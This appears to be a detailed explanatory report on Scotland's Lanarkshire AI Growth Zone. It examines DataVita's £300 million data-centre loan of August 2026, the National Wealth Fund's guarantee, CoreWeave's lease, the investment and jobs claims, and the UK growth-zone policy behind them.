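# The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone: the £300 million loan of August 2026 and Dell's move

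## The August 2026 announcement, the companies and the AI Growth Zone policy

The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone is an area around Chapelhall, near Airdrie in central Scotland, where the UK government wants companies to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). On 18 August 2026 DataVita, the Scottish company developing the zone, obtained a loan package of about £300 million to expand one data centre there and build another. On the same day, the US technology company Dell said it would move its Scottish team to an office in the zone. UK ministers announced both in one press release, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, but the companies made their decisions separately, and Dell is neither borrowing nor lending any of the £300 million. The release also forecasts more than 3,400 jobs across the whole zone over a period of years. Ministers had already given the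 UK Parliament that figure in January 2026, when they designated the zone and before either company's decision.

### The companies and the public investors

The property company HFD Group owns DataVita, which has built and run data centres in Scotland for more than ten years. DataVita is the country's largest independent operator, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026), and its customers include central government, councils and universities. The loan pays for two of DataVita's data centres, DV1 and DV3, both at Chapelhall. Another, DV2, is in Glasgow.

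CoreWeave is a US company that installs AI chips in data centres and rents out the computing power. Its customers include many of the leading AI laboratories. It has taken a 15-year lease on all the capacity that the loan pays for, so the new space is not intended for the councils and universities that use DataVita's older services.

Dell's announced role in Lanarkshire is as an office tenant, although it makes servers and storage equipment for data centres as well as personal computers. Its Scottish team will move into Mercury House, a building in what the developers call the AI Innovation Park. Steve Young, who runs Dell's UK business, attributed the move to the "growing community of organisations" working on AI there.

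Two public investors are also involved. The National Wealth Fund, which belongs to the UK government, uses loans, investments and guarantees to draw private money into projects. It provided only a guarantee here, promising to cover part of three commercial banks' losses, up to £202 million, if DataVita failed to repay them. Its chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, argued that private finance is hard to find for new kinds of infrastructure on this scale. The fund had not supported computing capacity in the UK before. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which belongs to the Scottish Government, committed £35 million of its own to the loan, and the guarantee does not cover that money. Its investment directors gave a commercial reason, that demand for AI infrastructure is growing, and a strategic one, that they want Scotland to have some of its own.

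### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely. In an AI data centre, specialised chips, usually graphics processing units, do most of the computing by carrying out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The chips sit in racks of servers, and fast network cables connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single task. The building also holds transformers, batteries and backup generators to power the chips, and a lot of cooling equipment, because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. DataVita plans closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same fluid instead of using a constant supply of fresh water.

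The computers do two kinds of work. Training builds an AI model from large amounts of data. Inference uses a finished model, for example to answer a question or write software.

Developers state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how much equipment can run at once. Floor area is a poor guide, since two halls of equal size can hold very different amounts of equipment. The number of chips is not much better, because owners replace chips every few years with models that do more work, while the power supply changes far more slowly. When Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said in August that "every megawatt is contracted", he meant that customers had already taken all the capacity in the financed project.

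The UK government has described 500 MW as enough to power 2 million homes, which works out at an average of 250 watts per home. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW). Megawatt figures are not always comparable, because one developer may quote the power available to the computers and another the whole site's connection, which also has to supply the cooling. Readers also can't always tell from a figure alone whether it describes a planned campus or a building that is already running.

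### Where AI Growth Zones came from

The policy began with the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at the request of the science and technology secretary. Its fourth recommendation was to set up "AI Growth Zones" where developers could get planning approval and clean power more quickly. AI companies were looking for land and electricity, and Clifford expected them to go wherever governments moved fastest. He also thought the zones could steer investment towards places with spare energy, and gave post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland as examples.

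In his plan, Clifford called computing capacity "sovereign" if the public sector owns it or decides who uses it, and "domestic" if private companies own and run it inside the UK. Growth zones were meant to add domestic capacity. By that definition DV1 and DV3 are domestic, since a private company owns them and a US company has leased the space. The National Wealth Fund used "sovereign" more loosely when it described its guarantee as strengthening the UK's "sovereign AI capability". Nothing in the August announcements reserves any of the computers for public use.

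The UK government accepted the recommendation on the day it published the plan. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone, and said it would look for a private partner to build a data centre there, starting at 100 MW and growing to 500 MW.

For later zones it invited applications from local authorities and companies anywhere in the UK. The conditions are in the guidance page UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025). An applicant has to show:

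- access to at least 500 MW of power by 2030, and enough water for AI equipment on that scale;
- at least 100 acres (about 40 hectares) of land available for construction by 2028;
- planning permission, or a realistic plan for getting full permission by 2028;
- support from the local authority, and a team able to deliver the project.

Officials also favour sites with low-carbon generation nearby, spare room on the local grid and clear benefits for residents.

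An applicant can meet several of these conditions with a plan. For power, it can show either a confirmed grid connection or a credible proposal to generate electricity on the user's side of the connection. For planning, a document setting out the route to permission is enough. A site can therefore become an AI Growth Zone before it has its full power supply or planning permission, and the designation provides neither. The guidance describes the government's ability to speed up power connections as "extremely limited".

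### The November 2025 package

Five months after that guidance, the UK government made further promises in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). It called slow grid connections the single biggest obstacle to the zones, and offered the zones priority for grid capacity and, from April 2027, cheaper electricity in some regions. It also set out planning reforms, a new delivery unit and some money for the places that host data centres.

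The delivery unit was to be the only office developers and investors had to deal with. One of its teams looks for sites and investors and takes them through selection. A second team follows each zone after designation, with an account manager for the site and a taskforce that brings the developer together with utilities and officials. The taskforce's job is to clear obstacles to construction and to see that local people gain something from it.

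Each zone can receive up to an initial £5 million of direct public money to help local organisations adopt AI and to support research and start-ups, but not to subsidise construction. This is small compared with the £202 million guarantee, which came from a different part of the package. In that part, ministers said that the National Wealth Fund was ready to consider viable data centre projects in the zones. The fund first acted on this in Lanarkshire.

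Ministers placed the delivery unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham broke up within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, while an enlarged business department took on support for infrastructure and closer links with the National Wealth Fund, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Kanishka Narayan, who speaks for the government in the August press release, is AI minister in both departments and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* reports that the government had not publicly confirmed where the delivery unit had moved by early September.

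In October 2026 the new government published a Data Centre Covenant, which applies to data centres in general and sets five tests, covering energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and UK suppliers, and security. A data centre that passes them and that ministers judge "strategic" may get further help, including a better place in the queue for grid power. Ministers have not yet defined "strategic", as Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) points out, so being in a growth zone may not be enough to qualify.

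### Five zones, and the early evidence

The five zones are Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Lanarkshire was the latest when Dods Political Intelligence listed them in September 2026, and no sixth appears to have followed. By January 2026 the government was attributing £28.2 billion of prospective investment and more than 15,000 jobs to the five zones. Dods Political Intelligence treats those totals mainly as commitments and forecasts, which seems right.

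Evidence that designation speeds up building is thin so far. The property data firm Search Acumen analysed planning figures from a freedom of information request, reported in Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. South Oxfordshire, the district around Culham, had one relevant planning permission in 2025, the year the zone began, compared with five in 2024. These figures don't support the claim that the zones have already made planning faster, but they are a weak test because they cover one district for one year, and large applications often take longer than that to prepare.

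*Zoned Out*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, criticises how ministers made the policy. The group examined records of meetings between July 2024 and June 2026. It found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations, and that the government had held no national public consultation on the zones. Ministers and the most senior officials met local authorities only once before designating their areas. The group wants a pause on new zones and new AI data centres until stricter rules exist.

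It is easy to read too much into the finding about councils. The records cover only ministers and the most senior civil servants, so they would not show contact with more junior officials. Applicants also need written support from their local authority. The finding about national consultation is harder to dispute.

The same research casts doubt on the investment figures. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter article by someone who advised on the research, uses the North East as an example. Ministers had said that the zone there could attract up to £20 billion. Officials later explained that this was an estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region also had planning permission six months before the area became a zone. None of this shows that the Lanarkshire figures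 have the same origin, but it is a good reason to ask, for any zone, how much of the headline sum a named company has agreed to spend.

### What London decides and what Edinburgh decides

The UK government cannot provide some of what an AI Growth Zone offers in England to a zone in Scotland, because growth zone policy involves powers divided between the UK and Scottish governments. Scotland's own parliament and government control planning, local taxation and education, while the UK government controls most of energy policy.

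| Matter | Who decides for Lanarkshire | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Status as an AI Growth Zone | UK government | Brings access to the delivery unit and the zone's local fund |
| Grid access and electricity charges | UK government, with the regulator Ofgem and the system operator NESO | The planned electricity discount is larger in Scotland than in England |
| Planning permission | North Lanarkshire Council and Scottish ministers | The detailed reforms of November 2025 apply to England |
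| Business rates (a tax on commercial property) | Scottish Government sets the framework | The promise that councils keep all the growth for 25 years applies to England |
| Public investment | Both governments, through separate institutions | The National Wealth Fund and the Scottish National Investment Bank both joined the August package |

The division matters most in planning. In England, the November 2025 package would give growth zones more weight in national planning policy, protect land for them and make it easier for ministers to take over a stalled application. For Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, it contains only a one-sentence promise to work with the devolved administrations on reducing planning barriers. UK ministers can designate a site at Chapelhall but cannot give DataVita permission to build on it.

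The council also misses out on business rates. The UK government estimated that English authorities could gain roughly £5 million to £10 million a year from each completed site. North Lanarkshire was promised no equivalent in that package, although the Scottish Government could make its own arrangement.

The UK and Scottish governments have both supported the project so far. Stephen Flynn, the Scottish Government's economy secretary, welcomed the August loan as a milestone and promised to keep working with DataVita. North Lanarkshire Council or Scottish ministers would still have to decide each planning application on its merits.

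## From the CoreWeave contract to AI Growth Zone status (September 2025 to January 2026)

When UK ministers designated the Lanarkshire zone in January 2026, DataVita already had CoreWeave as a customer and the council's approval in principle for a new data centre at Chapelhall. The designation came with a much larger plan for up to 500 MW of computing and £8.2 billion of private investment. Most of that plan had neither a named investor nor planning permission.

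### The first £1.5 billion

On 17 September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit to the UK, DataVita announced that CoreWeave would invest £1.5 billion in AI infrastructure at DataVita's Scottish sites. According to Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita, CoreWeave in £1.5bn Scottish AI investment*, the companies mainly cited Scotland's plentiful renewable electricity and its cool climate, which allows a closed-loop system to chill the equipment with very little water. Mike Mattacola, a general manager at CoreWeave, added that the company could build there quickly and at a competitive cost. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the deal a vote of confidence in Britain.

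That report gives a sum of money but no capacity in megawatts, opening date or length of contract. The loan announcement of August 2026 mentions CoreWeave's 15-year lease on DV1 and DV3. Ministers later counted the £1.5 billion Scottish project as part of the £2.5 billion that CoreWeave was investing in AI across the UK.

### Planning permission for DV3

At that point DataVita had one data centre at Chapelhall, DV1, which opened in 2016 and could supply 24 MW. Earlier in 2025 the company had applied to add an external plant building, and by December the council had given conditional permission to raise DV1's capacity to 40 MW.

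By mid-November DataVita had also applied to build DV3 next door, on 1.8 hectares (4.4 acres) of cleared industrial land on York Road. The building would probably have three storeys, but the application gave little other detail, according to BeBeez's *DataVita files to expand data center campus in Glasgow, Scotland* (2025), a reprint of a report by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. DataVita was already talking about offering up to 500 MW in future.

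The council's public notice of 26 November (Public Notice Portal, *York Road, Chapelhall*, 2025) doesn't name the applicant, but the site and date match DV3. The council approved the scheme, with conditions, in a letter of 8 January 2026, according to New Project Media's *DataVita receives approval from North Lanarkshire Council for DV3 data centre plans*. The building's computing capacity was still unclear.

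This was planning permission in principle, which in Scotland settles whether a data centre can go on the land but leaves the design for later. The developer must then submit the details and get the council's approval before building. A notice of April 2026 on the Public Notice Portal (2026) lists one such application for the York Road site. Another notice on the portal, from later in the year, covers site access, internal roads, biodiversity, barriers beside the trunk road and the feasibility of a heat network. The notices invite comments and don't record what the council decided.

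Both buildings that the August loan pays for therefore had at least permission in principle three weeks before the zone existed. Designation can't have led to those permissions, though it may have helped DataVita finance the buildings.

### The choice of Lanarkshire

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in November 2025 that Scotland would get at least one growth zone in the new year, according to the law firm CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request, confirms that officials in Edinburgh hold the application for Chapelhall and that it came from a third party. The third party was almost certainly DataVita, because UK ministers later credited their figures to DataVita's proposals for the site.

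The Scottish Government refused to release the application, saying it contains confidential assumptions about a live project, including material relevant to continuing negotiations. It did release a due diligence document that its officials had drafted to support a growth zone bid, but removed passages about other proposed sites, so it had evidently considered more than one. Richard Lochhead, then the Scottish business minister, said that the government and its enterprise agencies had worked with prospective Scottish sites throughout the bidding to strengthen their proposals.

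The response lists only one meeting between the Scottish Government and the developers before the designation, an "introductory discussion" with DataVita and CoreWeave in December 2025. That seems late for an introduction, although the list may leave out contacts with the enterprise agencies. UK ministers made the final choice. While the application stays secret, people outside government can't check how DataVita proposed to meet the entry conditions on power and land.

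DV3's 4.4 acres fell far short of the 100 acres required. On 19 January 2026, ten days before the designation, DataVita lodged pre-application notices for two much bigger sites, a formal step before a large planning application in Scotland. The sites cover 212 hectares (about 520 acres), most of it green belt. The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre* reports that on 20 January Colin MacPhail, a board member of the Scottish Government's nature agency, NatureScot, emailed its chair and chief executive in confidence. He told them the developers expected ministers to name North Lanarkshire as a growth zone on 29 January.

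### What ministers announced on 29 January

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the designation that day in the UK Government's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*, and ministers gave Parliament a shorter account in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). DataVita would deliver the zone in partnership with CoreWeave. The zone would have up to 500 MW of computing, about 20 times what DV1 could then supply, powered by on-site renewables.

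DataVita also forecast a power usage effectiveness of 1.15. This is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity its computers use. If the 500 MW refers to the computers alone, the whole site would need about 575 MW.

Ministers described a site of 9,000 acres, or about 36 square kilometres. The two areas in DataVita's January notices make up roughly 6% of that. Wind and solar farms would presumably take up much of the rest. In July, campaigners were still complaining that they didn't know how far the zone extended.

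Besides the data centres, DataVita planned innovation parks with laboratories, space for robotics research and advanced manufacturing units. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named UK AI Growth Zone* explains that some companies and researchers want to work close to large amounts of computing power. The company also promised a venture fund for Scottish start-ups. The government forecast more than 3,400 jobs, including 50 apprenticeships, and contributed £5 million.

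Ministers made a much weaker promise about waste heat. They said that once the site was fully running, "plans will be explored" to send heat from the cooling systems to University Hospital Monklands, but nobody committed to building the pipes. The conditions on DV3's planning permission are a little firmer, since they require DataVita to submit details on the feasibility of a heat network, but the public notice doesn't mention the hospital.

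The release's notes to editors contain two qualifications that most of the January coverage left out. DataVita supplied the jobs and investment figures as part of its proposals to develop the site, and the release does not mention any independent check of them. Growth zone status also depends on DataVita meeting agreed milestones and legal requirements. Ministers did not list the milestones or explain what would happen if the company missed one, so it is hard to judge how strict the condition is.

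The zone depends heavily on one developer, DataVita. Data Centre Review's *Lanarkshire becomes Scotland's first AI Growth Zone, UK's fifth* (2026) contrasts it with zones such as the North East of England, where the plans involve several data centre operators. If DataVita struggled to raise money or get planning permission, no second operator in Lanarkshire would be ready to carry on.

### How much of the £8.2 billion is identified

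The government described the £8.2 billion as "committed" in its press release. In a statement to Parliament the same day, it said the zone "will crowd in" the money, meaning that public support would draw in private investors who had not yet signed up. News reports also differed. The Independent's *AI benefits to be felt 'across community', Kendall says* reported that the zone had already attracted the full sum, while Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* (2026) reported that DataVita was "aiming to secure" it.

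The last description fits the evidence best. Committed money is money that someone is bound to provide, and no one has published a list of investors bound to provide a total of £8.2 billion. DataVita did not obtain its £300 million loan until nearly seven months later. North Lanarkshire Council also used more cautious wording than the press release, writing that the plans "could mean" more than £8 billion, subject to planning permission.

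There is no public breakdown of the figure. According to another Data Center Dynamics report reprinted by BeBeez, it covers both the data centres and 1 GW of renewable energy projects, so part of it was based on a power plan that has since changed.

The total probably includes CoreWeave's £1.5 billion. Ministers called CoreWeave one of the site's key backers, and the head of its international business, Ben Richardson, cited the investment in the same press release. If so, it makes up about 18% of the total. But CoreWeave had announced the investment four months before the designation, so the zone can't have attracted it.

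Two more sums have become public since January. One is the loan of about £300 million for DV1 and DV3. The other is £849.6 million that DataVita wants to spend on building DV4, according to Data Centre Review's *DataVita submits £850m DV4 plans in Scotland's first AI Growth Zone*. Adding both to CoreWeave's £1.5 billion gives about £2.65 billion, or just under a third of the £8.2 billion. This total is generous, because DV4 is only a proposal and the loan may overlap with the £1.5 billion, which Lochhead described as a joint investment by DataVita and CoreWeave. Without DV4, the identified money comes to £1.8 billion at most, or 22%.

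Developers usually finance a large campus one building at a time, as customers sign up, and few would have £8.2 billion arranged at the start. A gap of this kind is therefore not evidence of bad faith, but the word "committed" is a problem because it suggests that the full sum was already arranged.

Similar doubts have arisen about other British projects. In March 2026 the trade publication Capacity discussed a Guardian investigation into "phantom investments" in data centres (*UK AI data centre investments*, 2026). The Guardian had questioned whether some of the announced money was real or new, and whether the promised jobs could be accounted for.

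### The community fund

The zone's community fund is to provide up to £543 million for North Lanarkshire over 15 years. Ministers said it could support things such as skills training, after-school coding clubs, local charities and foodbanks, and presented the fund as additional to the £8.2 billion. It is also separate from the government's £5 million and from the £1 million a year that HFD Group, DataVita's owner, promised to local charities and community groups.

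The £543 million fund will be "raised as data centre capacity comes online", according to the press release, so it will grow only as DataVita builds and opens data centres. Spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to about £36 million a year, several times what the UK government expects an English council to gain in business rates from a completed growth zone site.

If all 500 MW ran for the whole 15 years, the fund would need roughly £72,000 per megawatt each year. A megawatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 megawatt-hours, so this is about 0.8p for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. DataVita expected its power to cost less than 10p per kilowatt-hour, so that charge would be noticeable but not obviously unaffordable.

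However, the full 500 MW will not be in place from the start. At the same rate, a 40 MW data centre, the size DV1 has permission to reach, would bring in about £2.9 million a year. If capacity grew steadily from nothing to 500 MW over the 15 years, the fund would collect about £270 million, half the headline figure. To reach £543 million on that timetable, the average payment per megawatt would have to double. Ministers have not published a rate, so these sums only illustrate how much the total depends on the pace of construction.

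It is also unclear who will pay. Ministers said the money would come "as a direct result of the work carried out at the site", which suggests that DataVita, its tenants or both will contribute. They did not mention any contract or planning agreement that would oblige a company to do so. An independent board with local representation is to oversee the fund, but the announcement did not include the board's members or its rules for choosing projects.

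No payment from the fund was publicly known by December 2026. In July HFD still described the fund as worth "up to £543m" and had added to its possible uses. A spokesperson linked it to discussions with NatureScot about restoring peat and wetlands, planting trees and perhaps creating a national nature reserve in Lanarkshire.

### How people received the announcement

Politicians in Edinburgh and Lanarkshire welcomed the zone. Lochhead called it an endorsement of Scotland's strengths in renewable energy and research. Jim Logue, the leader of North Lanarkshire Council, thought it could be "truly transformative" for an area that was once the centre of Scottish heavy industry. The council also said in *Plans welcomed for North Lanarkshire* (2026) that the proposals would have to go through the full planning process, with consultation before any final decision.

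The technology industry's trade body, techUK, supported the designation but was worried about delivery. In *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026), it named planning, energy costs and grid connections as barriers the government still had to overcome. It also argued that a growth zone should get local organisations using AI as well as hosting the buildings.

Kat Jones, director of the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland, warned that developers often overstate the jobs that data centres create and that the buildings strain power grids, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News.

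A local conservation group later obtained the NatureScot emails and complained that public bodies had been arranging meetings with the developer while residents knew nothing about the zone. The group was also alarmed that minutes of a March 2026 meeting mention a possible "future phase" in South Lanarkshire. HFD replied that it holds options over land there but has no planned application or timetable. It argued that a responsible developer should talk to the nature agency early, and pointed out that it had lodged its planning notices before the designation.

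HFD is right about the dates, but they answer only part of the complaint. Residents could learn from the notices that DataVita wanted to develop two large sites near Chapelhall, but not that ministers were about to make the area a growth zone, which the developer already expected.

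## The £300 million loan and its public guarantee (August 2026)

DataVita borrowed £300 million in August 2026 to expand DV1 and build DV3. The package contains no grant, so the company has to repay all of it with interest, presumably from CoreWeave's rent. The loan is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion that the UK Government attached to the whole zone in January.

### Who lent the money

Three commercial banks, the Dutch ING and ABN AMRO and the Spanish Santander, provided £252.5 million of the £300 million loan. ING advised on and coordinated the deal. Santander is the agent, which normally means it passes payments and notices between the borrower and the other lenders. The National Wealth Fund guaranteed 80% of the banks' lending, or £202 million.

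The remaining £47.5 million or so has no guarantee. The Scottish National Investment Bank lent £35 million of it, which leaves about £12.5 million for Siemens Financial Services, the finance arm of the German industrial group. Siemens has not published its share, which could be somewhat higher or lower because the £300 million total is rounded.

| Lender | Amount lent | Guaranteed | At the lender's own risk |
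|---|---|---|---|
| ING, ABN AMRO and Santander | £252.5m | £202m | £50.5m |
| Scottish National Investment Bank | £35m | None | £35m |
| Siemens Financial Services | About £12.5m | None | About £12.5m |
| Total | About £300m | £202m | About £98m |

Private lenders therefore supplied about £265 million, or 88% of the cash, but carry only about £63 million of the risk. The two public institutions carry the other £237 million, or 79%, and would lose the most if DataVita could not repay. The UK government's description of the guarantee as "helping unlock" the package is accurate about the source of the cash but omits how the risk is divided.

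Unlike the commercial banks, the Scottish National Investment Bank has nobody to claim from if its loan is not repaid. A guarantee from the National Wealth Fund would only have moved that risk from one public institution to another, which may be why it has none. Siemens is the only private lender without any cover. It may have negotiated a higher interest rate or earlier repayment in return, but its terms are not public.

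### How the guarantee works

The National Wealth Fund's *Our products and terms* lists four kinds of guarantee. DataVita's is a financial guarantee, which lets lenders rely on the fund's ability to pay, rather than the borrower's, for an agreed part of a debt. The other kinds improve the credit quality of a project's wider debt, absorb the first losses on a group of small loans, or protect against a supplier or builder who fails to deliver. The fund does not guarantee revenue, so DataVita is not covered if CoreWeave stops paying its rent. But if DataVita then missed its loan payments, the guarantee would protect the banks.

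DataVita's contract with the fund is not public. The usual arrangement is, and the fund's lawyers explain it in Hogan Lovells' *UK Infrastructure Bank's Guarantee to support UK infrastructure projects* (2023), written when the fund still had its earlier name. Terms vary from deal to deal, but the normal sequence is:

1. The borrower asks the fund to guarantee a debt, and agrees to pay a regular fee for as long as the guarantee lasts.
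2. If the borrower misses a scheduled payment of interest or principal (the sum borrowed), the lenders claim the guaranteed share from the fund. It has five business days to pay.
3. If the fund fails to pay, the lenders can claim directly from the Treasury, which has two business days.
4. The borrower immediately owes the fund whatever it has paid out. The fund also takes over the lenders' rights for that amount, including their rights over any property the borrower pledged.

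The Treasury's promise in the third step is called the Sovereign Infrastructure Guarantee, and its full text is in the UK Infrastructure Bank's *Amendment and Restatement Agreement in relation to a Sovereign Infrastructure Guarantee (SIG)* (2023). Lenders can claim under the guarantee without first suing the fund or waiting for it to become insolvent. The Treasury must pay in full even if it has its own dispute with the fund, but it can refuse in some cases of fraud or if a claim rests on materially untrue statements. A claimant normally has 30 days after its original demand to send the Treasury the paperwork.

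Lenders are unlikely to need this step, because the fund expects to pay claims from its own resources. HM Treasury (2026) has published a separate agreement under which it will ensure the fund has enough money to meet its obligations.

Lenders can usually demand the whole debt immediately after a default, but the fund's guarantee normally follows the original repayment timetable. If DataVita stopped paying a few years into the loan, the fund would, on the usual terms, pay 80% of each instalment as it fell due rather than £202 million in a lump sum. These payments could continue for years while the lenders looked for another tenant or a buyer for the buildings.

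### Why a guarantee makes banks more willing to lend

A guarantee limits what the banks can lose. It also reduces the capital that regulators require them to hold against the loan. This capital comes largely from shareholders and costs more than deposits, so a loan that needs less of it is cheaper for a bank to make.

Under the simplest version of the capital rules, a bank holds capital worth 8% of a loan to a company and none against a sterling loan to the UK government. Without a guarantee, the banks would need about £20 million of capital for the £252.5 million tranche. If 80% of the tranche counted as lending to the government, they would need about £4 million. Large banks often use their own risk models, so the real figures will differ, but the guarantee would still reduce the capital required.

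This treatment is a main reason for the Treasury's backing. Hogan Lovells explain that regulators accept a guarantee for this purpose only if it is enforceable, direct, clear and quick to pay. The short payment deadlines exist partly to meet that test. The National Wealth Fund says the credit rating agency Moody's has confirmed that it regards the fund's guarantees as equivalent to the government's own.

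The banks should charge DataVita less interest on the guaranteed part of the loan, but DataVita has to pay the fund a fee for the guarantee. If the fee fully reflects the risk, the company may save very little. It could still get a larger or longer loan than the banks would have offered without the guarantee.

In December 2025 the fund announced a similar guarantee, of £800 million, for SSEN Transmission, which owns the high-voltage grid in the north of Scotland. It covered 80% of a £1 billion bank facility, the same share as in the Lanarkshire deal, and Santander was a lender in both. According to Innovation Zero's *National Wealth Fund backs major grid upgrade*, the guarantee gave SSEN access to longer bank loans that better match the life of the equipment. DataVita may also have wanted a longer loan, since its lease lasts 15 years and banks often prefer to lend for shorter periods.

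The Treasury began guaranteeing infrastructure debt directly in 2013, before the fund existed, and by the end of 2014 it had agreed £1.7 billion of guarantees for seven projects. The National Audit Office's *UK Guarantees scheme for infrastructure* (2015) reports that the scheme moved project risk to the government, and ultimately to taxpayers, in return for a fee, and that it gave lenders stronger protection than comparable European state schemes did. The main change since then is that the fund decides on guarantees and pays first, with the Treasury backing it.

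### What a default could cost

Suppose DataVita defaulted while it owed the three banks the full £252.5 million, and the lenders eventually recovered 60% of this by selling the buildings or finding a new tenant. They would get back £151.5 million and lose £101 million. If the fund and the banks shared the loss in proportion, the fund would lose £80.8 million and the banks £20.2 million.

The 60% recovery rate and the proportional sharing are assumptions, and the example excludes interest and legal costs. The fund's final loss would be smaller than its payments to the banks. It could pay out the full £202 million and then, perhaps years later, receive £121.2 million, its 80% share of the recoveries.

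The sharing rule makes a large difference. The contracts could instead give either the banks or the fund the first claim on any money recovered:

| Who has first claim on the £151.5m recovered | The fund loses | The banks lose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither: they share in proportion | £80.8m | £20.2m |
| The banks, for their unguaranteed £50.5m | £101m | Nothing |
| The fund, for its £202m | £50.5m | £50.5m |

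If the other two lenders also recovered 60%, the Scottish National Investment Bank would lose £14 million and Siemens about £5 million. With proportional sharing, the Scottish bank would lose 40p of every pound it lent, compared with 8p for the commercial banks. The two public institutions would lose £94.8 million in total.

A recovery rate of 60% could be optimistic. The most obvious way for DataVita to default is if CoreWeave stops paying, which would be most likely if demand for AI computing had collapsed. The buildings would then be hard to let to anyone else. With a recovery of only 30%, the fund would lose about £141 million under proportional sharing. But a developer usually draws a construction loan in stages and repays it over time, so at many points DataVita would owe much less than £252.5 million.

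Nobody outside the deal can estimate the risk properly, because the lenders and the fund have not disclosed:

- how long the loan lasts, its interest rate and its repayment schedule;
- the fee that DataVita pays for the guarantee;
- how the fund, the commercial banks, the Scottish National Investment Bank and Siemens rank when they claim on DataVita's assets;
- whether the £202 million limit includes unpaid interest or only the sum borrowed;
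- which assets DataVita has pledged, and whether its owner, HFD Group, would have to help repay.

The fee matters most for judging whether taxpayers got a fair deal. As an illustration, a fee of 1% a year on £202 million would bring in about £2 million a year, or £20 million over ten years if the guaranteed amount stayed the same. That would cover the expected cost of an £80.8 million loss if the chance of such a default over the decade were about one in four. If the chance were one in ten, the fund would make a good profit.

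### What the fund is supposed to do

The National Wealth Fund does not invest a national surplus, as Norway's oil fund does. In an interview with the investment magazine *IPE Real Assets*, the fund's former chief executive, John Flint, described the job as understanding the government's industrial policy and the market and "then going looking for problems".

HM Treasury's *Framework Document* (2026) sets out the fund's governing rules and its two objectives, which are to help tackle climate change and to support regional and local economic growth. Each private investment has to support the government's growth and clean energy missions, aim for a positive financial return, and be expected to attract significant private capital over time. The fund makes its own investment decisions within the Treasury's limits. It has £27.8 billion of financial capacity and can issue up to £10 billion of guarantees.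 DataVita's guarantee uses about 2% of that £10 billion.

Data centres are clearly within the National Wealth Fund's remit. Its five-year plan, *Unlocking the UK's Future*, includes AI among 25 target sectors, although not among the ten where the fund expects to do most. The plan mentions loans and guarantees for data centres, and financing alongside the AI Growth Zones. It also allows the fund to take more risk than a commercial lender would, but not to rescue companies in distress. The DataVita deal was the first under this part of the plan, as GlobalCapital's *DataVita lands wealth fund-backed £300m package for Scottish data centres* (2026) also reports.

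The loan fits the climate objective less well. When an investment is mainly for economic growth, the rules require the fund to ensure that the investment does no significant harm to the climate objective, and to be open about that assessment when announcing it. In its DataVita announcement, the National Wealth Fund cited Scotland's low-carbon electricity and closed-loop cooling. These are relevant selling points for the site, but they fall short of an assessment. The announcement contains no estimate of how much electricity the two data centres will use or what emissions they will cause.

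How much private capital the guarantee attracted depends on which money is counted. The Institute for Government's *National Wealth Fund* describes the fund's aim of attracting £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. Private lenders supplied £265 million of cash here, but public cover protected £202 million of it. Their unprotected lending comes to only 27p for each pound that the public institutions put at risk. The fund can reasonably count other private money in the project, including CoreWeave's spending on equipment, although CoreWeave had announced its investment 11 months before the guarantee.

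### Did the project need public support?

The fund argues that private finance is hard to secure, which is plausible for DataVita. The company was borrowing £300 million for two buildings with a single tenant, in an industry where equipment and prices change quickly. Danny Quinn of DataVita said such an investment in Scotland would have been "unthinkable just two or three years ago". If so, the banks had few Scottish projects to compare it with.

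But a 15-year lease on all the capacity is the kind of contract lenders want. The fund's five-year plan lists uncertain revenue among the reasons banks stay out of new sectors, and DataVita had already removed much of that uncertainty. The lease's value to a bank depends on CoreWeave's finances, about which there was some doubt. The fund also generally expects a company to have customers, or a clear route to finding them, before it lends, so the lease helped DataVita qualify for public support even though it weakened the case that the company needed it.

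The timing also raises doubt about whether DataVita needed the guaranteed loan. When the loan was announced, Quinn said that work was well advanced and that the first facility would be complete before the end of the year. DataVita evidently did not need the loan to start building, though it may have needed it to finish. Developers often begin with their own money or short-term borrowing when they expect a bank loan to follow, and the fund could have indicated its support months before August.

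The lenders' behaviour is also ambiguous. Siemens lent without a guarantee, and the three banks accepted £50.5 million of unprotected risk, so some private lenders were willing to rely on DataVita. They might have been less willing without the guarantee, because a half-funded data centre is poor security for a loan. The best evidence would be whether DataVita received offers of an unguaranteed loan, but neither DataVita nor the fund has published any.

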